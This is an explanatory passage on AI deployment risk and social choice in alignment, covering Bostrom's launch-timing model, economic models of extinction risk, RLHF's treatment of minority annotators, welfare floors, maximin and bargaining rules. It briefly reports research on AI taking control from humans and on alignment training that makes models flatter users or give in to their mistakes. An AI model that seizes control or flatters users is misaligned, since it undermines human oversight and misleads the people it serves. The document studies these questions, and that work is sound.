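The same concern for results can favor an odd choice when the harm is death. Suppose one option carries a 20% chance that everyone dies, and the other is certain to kill a fifth of people, chosen by lot. Each person has an 80% chance of surviving either way, so the two options are equal under the ex ante Pareto test and in total expected years of life. Someone who cares only about equality between people may prefer the first, because everyone shares the same fate. But that option could end humanity, while the second would leave more than six billion people alive.

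### Sharing benefits with everyone at risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what people who never agreed to the gamble would be owed under a fair policy. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, she shares the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well.

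They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle. Policymakers should consider compensating people for the chance of harm, especially where nobody could pay for the harm itself because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. They also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits that go to others, could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

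In the 100-person example, someone with 60 years left would need a gain worth about 12.3 years, if they survive, to make up for a 17% risk. The release would give them 10 more years, so a share of its profits worth another 2.3 years would be enough. People who don't want the extra years would need the whole 12.3 in some other form, and some of them might not accept any amount.

Bostrom and colleagues think the gains could be shared at little cost. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size when they wrote, 5% of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year, far more than any company or politician has yet offered. But the payments depend on someone keeping the promise after the AI is released, and paying people does not mean they agreed to the risk.

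### Surgery without the patient's consent

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence should be compared to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. The baseline for judging whether deployment is a Pareto improvement is therefore itself dangerous.

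His simplest model uses the same arithmetic as the 10-year example, with a much bigger prize. People have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises expected years if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97%. If people would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 33%.

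A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and that the risk of disaster falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting saves lives by making the launch safer but costs the lives of people who die in the meantime. The best moment to launch is when the two effects balance:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

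Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to 19%, or immediately if it is already lower.

| Risk if launched today | Best delay | Best delay if people discount the future by 3% a year |
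|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |

Faster safety work makes a large difference. If safety work halved the risk every year, a developer starting at a 50% risk would wait about four years and launch at 3.4%. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study that system and use it in their work. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

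People who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worse off therefore shortens the best delay. This reverses the three-group example, where the prioritarian test was harder to pass than the utilitarian one. The best delay is much longer, however, on the view that a life is complete at around 70, so that dying young is a tragedy but living to 200 adds little. The young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive at 80 mainly because people are often ill and lonely by then.

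The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon would get from the patient before operating. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. The release in the 100-person example would fail that condition by 60 to 40. He also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He thinks an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

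Readers made similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One was that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a count of life-years includes neither wish. Some pointed out that AI could bring about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Another reader thought Bostrom should have said more about medicine that extends life without superintelligence. In his model, such medicine does justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

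Bostrom replied that counting only the interests of existing people is one part of a fuller view, which deserves study but is not what he would endorse all things considered. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means a regulator can't use the 97% figure to decide which risks are acceptable. The figure shows how much risk a person should take if they care only about the length of their own life and believe that success would give them another 1,400 years.

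### Growth against extinction

Most of the appeal of Bostrom's gamble comes from longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk would be worth taking for higher incomes. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. A planner who adds up everyone's utility decides how long to run the AI before switching it off for good. After that, the risk disappears and consumption stays constant.

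Another year of AI is worth having if 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. This holds as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that it is now worth about 6 times as much, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

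The number γ determines how fast utility rises with consumption. It has the same role as η in the formulas for adding up incomes. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant for the value of being alive.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | About 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

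The planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone when γ is 1, but stops within five years when γ is 2. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner would never turn the AI on in any of the three cases, because the critical ratio would be 5 and people are already above it.

When γ is above 1, extra consumption can raise utility only up to a limit. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so a planner making a one-time choice would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for it. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), there is no limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

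Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left their yearly consumption unchanged, a planner who counted every year equally would accept any risk of extinction below 50%. Jones also finds that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI reduces mortality. So a developer that wants to justify a serious risk has to show that its system will save lives, not just make people richer.

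Growiec and Prettner reach similar conclusions about AI that takes control from humans. If the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, their planner would often rather not develop transformative AI. Only unlimited gains from consumption reverse this result, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety research.

These models treat humanity as a single decision-maker. Everyone in Jones's model has the same income, life expectancy and attitude to risk, so they all agree on which gambles to take. In reality, people with different values of γ would have to share one decision, and some would strongly object to a risk that others find attractive.

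### Adopting slowly enough to learn

Jones's planner knows the risk from the start, whereas the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) can learn about it. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector and lets output grow faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to return to the old technology.

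In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the adopting sectors stuck. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future by 4% a year.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and moves on to riskier ones as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

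A better technology can take longer to spread. It does more damage when people misuse it, so the planner keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors for longer. By their formula, the first sectors would still adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18. When potential damage is small, faster growth justifies quicker adoption overall.

Private firms adopt transformative AI too quickly, because they ignore much of the harm they might do to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation that does great damage to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where those are impractical, a temporary ban in the sectors with the most potential for harm.

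The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so waiting does not slow its learning. If people could learn about the dangers only by using the technology, the planner would have a reason to experiment earlier. The planner is also neutral about risk, and a more cautious one might wait longer. Finally, the model measures damage in lost output and assumes that some sectors can recover by switching away from the technology, so it suits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction.

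### People who may never be born

A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would also keep any later generations from being born. Someone who never exists has no baseline, so the Pareto test excludes them. If every living person willingly accepted a 30% risk of extinction in return for a longer life, the gamble would pass the test.

The test also misses harm to people who do get born. A large enough change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so a few generations after a release almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Suppose the release leaves them in a poor and badly governed world where life is still worth living. It has made none of them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. For the same reason, the test doesn't count people born into a wonderful future as better off.

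A sum of everyone's well-being can include future people, but they may then make up almost all of it. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in a hundred million would then be worth 10²⁷ lives on average, which is more than a hundred million billion times the number of people alive today.

With numbers like these, present people hardly affect the total. Suppose that delaying a medical superintelligence for a century would lead to six billion deaths, roughly what 170,000 deaths a day add up to. The delay would still raise the expected total if it made extinction even slightly less likely. A brutal system of surveillance could raise it for the same reason. And if humanity would eventually die out without advanced AI, maximizing the total might require living people to accept a dangerous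 release for the sake of the distant future.

The two approaches can lead to launch dates decades apart for the same system. Suppose the risk of extinction from a launch is 10% now and falls by a tenth each year, while other causes bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Under Bostrom's model of existing people's interests, it is best to launch immediately, because 10% is below the 19% threshold. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait until another year's delay added at least as much risk from other causes as it removed from the launch. That takes about 22 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%.

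In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes from this kind of difference that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A developer's leaders may therefore sincerely call a risk worth taking when it is worth taking only for them.

One compromise is to count future people through the wishes of those already alive. If a grandmother cares whether humanity continues, its extinction is a loss by her own standards, which the ex ante Pareto test can count. Bostrom's critics think most people care about this a great deal. He answered that voters and governments put little weight on people who haven't been conceived yet, but critics pointed to rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. This compromise protects future people only as far as the living care about them.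 A regulator who thinks that is too little could set a limit on extinction risk, similar to a welfare floor, that no benefit to the living can justify exceeding.

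## Whether an alignment target can guarantee that no group loses

A regulator can impose a welfare floor when it licenses an AI system. A developer could instead try to build the floor into the alignment target, so that training stops the system from sacrificing one group for another. Whether this can work depends first on how RLHF handles disagreement between people.

### How RLHF turns many opinions into one score

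Annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict those picks. The usual formula is:

chance of picking answer 1 = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

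Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a formal answer and 30% a chatty one. The scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, and training penalizes departures from its original behavior with strength 1, it will write the formal answer 70% of the time. With a strength of 0.1, it will do so more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering the penalty can therefore remove nearly all of the minority's influence, even though nobody decided that the minority should count for less.

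Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, demonstrated the problem using film reviews. Most people in their data wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. They also proved that the more unusual a group's preferences are, and the smaller its share of the feedback, the worse a single reward model must fit that group.

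Developers could aim for two different guarantees. Unanimity, much like the Pareto principle, requires the reward model to score answer A above answer B whenever everyone prefers A. It applies only when everyone agrees, so a model that always followed the same majority's preferences could satisfy it perfectly. A welfare floor requires the model's behaviour to leave each person or group at or above some level of welfare, which is closer to requiring a Pareto improvement.

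### When everyone prefers the same answer

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward learning can fail even the seemingly easy test of unanimity when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

For example, in a small case based on their proof, each answer has two features, detail and examples. Two thirds of annotators value both equally. The other third dislike detail and don't care about examples.

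| Answer | Detail | Examples | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotators split two to one in favour of the longer answer on every pair. The scores that best fit these votes are evenly spaced, about 0.47 apart. Going from medium to long adds only one unit of detail, so a unit of detail must be worth 0.47. Going from short to medium adds one unit of detail and one of examples but raises the score by the same 0.47, so examples get a weight of zero.

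If we add a near-copy of the short answer with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more examples, both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model gives it a lower score because the score depends only on detail. Even if every annotator votes for the copy over the original, those votes hardly affect training, because the two answers are so alike that their scores will be nearly equal anyway. In the full proof, Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three answers.

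The result covers a broad family of training methods, including the usual form of RLHF. These methods can violate unanimous preferences because a formula links the scores of different answers. If training could score each answer independently, and annotators compared every pair equally often, it would respect unanimous preferences. But a reward model needs some formula to score answers nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues offer a voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and still produces a linear reward, though it would replace the usual training method.

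Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, looked for a way to keep that method. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity matters more here because three principles often agree about a pair of answers, while thousands of annotators rarely do. A rule that violates unanimity can give the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

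More flexible reward models don't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its parameters. They expect the same of deeper networks. However, their counterexamples grow with the model, and the one for a polynomial of degree 10 has 112 carefully arranged answers.

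Changing the data worked better. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward respects unanimity, even on pairs nobody has compared, if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across every possible direction. Real data won't look like this, but developers can rescale the differences and collect more comparisons in underrepresented directions. Rescaling would have given the vote on the near-copy much more influence.

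These proofs use constructed cases, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Such failures may be rare, and a developer could test for them. Disagreement is much more common, and a group needs a guaranteed minimum outcome when its preferences conflict with those of others.

### A floor under each group

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a simple way to add welfare floors. They summarise a model's behaviour in an impact vector, a short list of numbers measuring how strongly its choices favour each feature people care about. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by how much that person values the feature. A model that chooses at random has an impact of zero, so everyone's welfare is zero.

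Suppose an AI system distributes donated food. It makes two types of decision, where to send a delivery (the town or the village) and when to send it (today or tomorrow). The impact on the first type is the share of deliveries sent to the town minus one half, and the impact on the second is the share sent today minus one half, so each lies between −½ and ½. Group A lives in the town and has a weight of 0.7, and Group B lives in the village and has a weight of 0.3.

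| | Value of choosing the town | Value of delivering today |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 1 |
| Group B | −3 | 1 |

The system gets the highest weighted total by always choosing the town and always delivering today, which gives an impact of (½, ½). Group A's welfare is then 1.5 and group B's is −1, for a weighted total of 0.75. Group B would be better off if the system tossed a coin for every decision.

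Harm-bounded alignment maximises the same weighted total, but no one's welfare may fall below a floor. With a floor of zero, the system still always delivers today but sends only two thirds of deliveries to the town, which gives an impact of (1/6, ½). Group A's welfare falls to 0.83, group B's rises to 0, and the weighted total falls to 0.58.

The floor acts as extra weight on the group it protects. Leaning further towards the town gives A a weighted gain of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and B a weighted loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so without a floor the system leans that way as far as it can. Under the floor, B's effective weight is the one that would make the gain and loss equal, which is 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47. This is 40% of the new total weight. A group already above its floor gets no extra weight.

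The extra weight also shows how much the weighted total falls when B's floor rises. Raising the floor by 0.1 would lower the total by about 0.017, or 0.1 times the extra weight. But the new weights can't replace the floor. At 0.47 the system is indifferent between the town and the village, so a developer who kept the weights and dropped the floor could end up back at (½, ½).

A floor of zero depends less on comparing different people's welfare than a weighted sum does. If all of B's values were twice as large, B would still break even when two thirds of deliveries went to the town. But maximizing the weighted sum would then mean always choosing the village, and A would become the group that needed protection.

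Floors give people a reason to exaggerate. If B claimed to lose 6 instead of 3 from each step towards the town, the system would send only 58% of deliveries there, and B's true welfare would be 0.25 instead of 0. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists several methods meant to give people a reason to report honestly. One is to settle each decision the way a randomly chosen person would. This removes any gain from lying, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a floor.

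### The test on 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries made over 200,000 comparisons between language model answers. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, described the answers by 15 features, and estimated how much each annotator valued each feature. Then they calculated each annotator's welfare under several alignment targets.

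Some annotators ended up with welfare below zero when the target was total welfare, under RLHF, and under the method that follows a randomly chosen person. With a welfare floor, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose towards zero. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. Wojtowicz and colleagues show these results in charts and don't report how many people were harmed.

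These are calculations from estimated preferences, not reports from people who used a retrained chatbot. The average annotator made 57 comparisons, and the estimates correctly predicted about three quarters of the choices that weren't used to produce them. A floor for one person is therefore only as reliable as a rough guess about what that person wants. Estimates for large groups should be more accurate, but group averages can hide individual losses.

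### Better than a coin toss

In these calculations, a model that picks at random between two answers scores zero, so a developer can always meet a floor of zero by making the model random. But that floor guarantees very little. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and one answer is dangerously wrong, a random model gives that answer half the time.

The developer also influences which answers go into each pair. Replacing one answer with a worse one lowers the random baseline, so people seem to gain more from the same model. A developer could do this unintentionally, for example by drawing the second answer from an old model.

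A fairer baseline, which the mathematics allows, would be whatever people use now, such as a pharmacist, a search engine or the previous version of the model. Suppose a human dispatcher currently splits deliveries evenly between town and village and sends 80% of them out today, giving each group a welfare of 0.3. If neither group may fall below 0.3, the AI system can send at most 57% of deliveries to the town, down from 67% with the random baseline.

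But if the dispatcher had always favoured the town, a floor based on current welfare would protect the town's advantage, as the Pareto test would. One solution is to set each group's floor at its current welfare or at a minimum that everyone is owed, whichever is higher. But it may be impossible to meet all of these floors at once, and then someone has to decide which to lower.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer rule, which lets people lose if society gains enough. They assume each person cares partly about total welfare and partly about their own. With random choice as the baseline, group B would have to put at least 57% of its concern on the total to accept −1 in exchange for the extra welfare. Few people care that much about the total when they depend on the service themselves.

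### Maximin, bargaining and separate answers

A developer can raise the lowest group's reward as far as possible instead of setting a floor in advance. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups with similar preferences, train a separate reward model for each group, and then train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. This resembles the first step of leximin.

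Another option is Nash bargaining, which starts from a disagreement point, the welfare each party would have if they failed to agree. It maximises the product of everyone's gains above that point, so nobody ends up below it (*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, 2026). In the food example, with random choice as the disagreement point, the rules compare as follows. The RLHF row assumes that annotators always pick the option they value more and that the model chooses each option as often as they do.

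| Rule | Deliveries to the town | Group A | Group B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted total | 100% | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| RLHF | 70% | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Floor of zero | 67% | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash bargaining | 46% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Maximin and bargaining both protect B better than a floor of zero does, but they depend just as much on the baseline. We can infer only differences between rewards from people's picks, so B's rewards would fit its picks equally well if they were all 2 higher. Group A would then appear worse off for much of the range, and maximin would send 90% of deliveries to the town, leaving B at −0.7. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

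In bargaining, people with poor alternatives get less. If B's welfare without an agreement were −0.5 instead of 0, B would end up with 0.38 instead of 0.63. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to choose these no-agreement outcomes and usually leave them implicit. In its example, two people divide a pie, one indifferent to risk and the other cautious, and Nash bargaining gives the cautious person a third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both people the same fraction of their maximum possible welfare, gives the cautious person 38% of the pie.

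Both solutions also conflict with the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that a group that follows either solution can't consistently rank risky prospects by expected utility. Someone who rejects Harsanyi's premises for reasons of fairness may not mind this, but it would matter for an AI system that makes many decisions under risk.

When an answer affects only the person who asked, the groups may not have to compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets a model give different groups different answers, even when people belong to several groups. Each group's benchmark is the policy that would be best for that group if all its members were treated the same.

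They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one comparison from each person in the training data. For the worst-served of six groups, the benchmark policy gave about 8% more welfare than their method, 12% more than choosing coffees at random, and 28% more than a standard method that treats everyone alike. Training on the whole population raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random choice would have.

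The general guarantee is weaker than these results. Even if people are 98% likely to choose an answer they rate as perfect over one they rate as worthless, a group could receive only about half its benchmark welfare. The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members share a favourite.

Fitting a model to each group can also widen the gaps between groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four language models to 13 American demographic groups using survey answers. With the most effective method, the models matched every group's opinions better than before, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened for politics, gender and marital status, and probably for education and income. This change would pass the Pareto test because every group gained on this measure.

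However, the measure was agreement with a group's most common opinions, which is not the same as serving its members well. The training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to their mistakes, and the size of the change differed between groups. A group kept above a minimum on one measure of welfare could therefore still lose on another.

Separate answers don't resolve the food example either, because each delivery can go to only one place. They also don't work for an AI system that allocates kidneys or redraws bus routes.

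### When people expect different things

The rules so far assume that people disagree about what they want. If they also disagree about what will happen, a system that serves them efficiently may gradually stop serving some of them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

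If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Both prefer this arrangement before they see the cake. Always splitting the cake is therefore not Pareto efficient by their own expectations, but the arrangement they prefer will leave one of them with nothing.

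Critch and Russell proved that an efficient system has to change the weight it gives each person over time, depending on how well that person predicted what the system observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that a cake is red, while Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. If the system sees that the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and the system gives her the whole cake. After three such observations, her weight would be 729 times his.

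Alice and Bob are in effect betting against each other, as Priya and Tom were, so the no-betting rule would rule out their arrangement. A welfare floor would too, if it applied to what people actually receive.

The danger is greater for an AI system that serves many people for decades, because the people whose interests come to count for less in its decisions may have had less information. Villagers with poor schools might make worse predictions than a city's economists, but their interests matter just as much. A developer who wants to protect everyone may therefore have to give up some efficiency, judged by people's own expectations in advance.

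### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preference aggregation altogether. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. For example, RLHF records the same choice whether an annotator picks a polite answer over a rude one as a matter of taste or because they think an assistant ought to be polite to everyone.

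One proposal is to train each AI system to follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. For example, a pharmacist shouldn't reveal a customer's prescriptions to her neighbours, however many of them are curious. A standard can protect the customer without anyone measuring how much she values her privacy.

This account explains many everyday duties well. It helps less when the negotiators can't agree, because the outcome without a deal then works like a disagreement point, and groups with better alternatives can hold out for better terms. The town and the village might both accept that food should go where people need it, and still disagree about which of them needs it more.

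OpenAI and Anthropic publish standards for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. People who give the model no instructions must rely mainly on the other values, especially harm minimisation. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI asked models to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including content creators and the general public.

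Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, separates the people Claude acts for from everyone else. If Claude negotiates for a customer, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a possible harm is, and to follow a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make biological weapons.

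Minimising or weighing harm does not set a welfare floor for everyone, because a large enough benefit can still justify some harm. This is probably sensible, since a model that refused whenever anyone might lose couldn't help a shopkeeper compete with the shop next door. Absolute limits work better for a short list of extreme harms, where refusing gives up little by comparison.

### Why a floor on answers does not protect wages

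The welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues measure depends only on the choices the model makes when people use it. A translator might find the model's advice on tax and grammar excellent, which would put her measured welfare well above any guaranteed minimum. It would stay there even if her clients began using the same model to translate their documents and stopped hiring her.

If someone loses $10,000 a year in income and the model's answers are worth $1,200 a year to her, a floor on the value of those answers would count only the $1,200 gain.

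The translator loses wages because thousands of clients choose the model over her, and no single answer causes the loss. Each client gets a good translation, and if the model refused one of them, that client would probably use a rival's model. How much she loses depends on prices, competitors and how easily she can find other work. To account for her wages in the alignment target, a developer would have to predict all of this during training, and then make the model worse at translation or have it turn customers away.

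The annotators can't correct for this by choosing differently, because they only compare two answers that the model might give. Their choices don't show whether they would prefer that nobody used the model for translation. Many of the people who lose work also never become annotators, so their preferences are missing from the data. An alignment target based on that data gives those preferences no weight and doesn't guarantee that these people end up no worse off.

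A training floor could cover wages when the AI system controls who works and what they earn. If a hospital lets an AI system assign shifts, and so set each nurse's hours, the hospital could require that no nurse's pay fall below its current level. But if the system's efficient scheduling led the hospital to employ fewer nurses, the floor would not apply to that decision.
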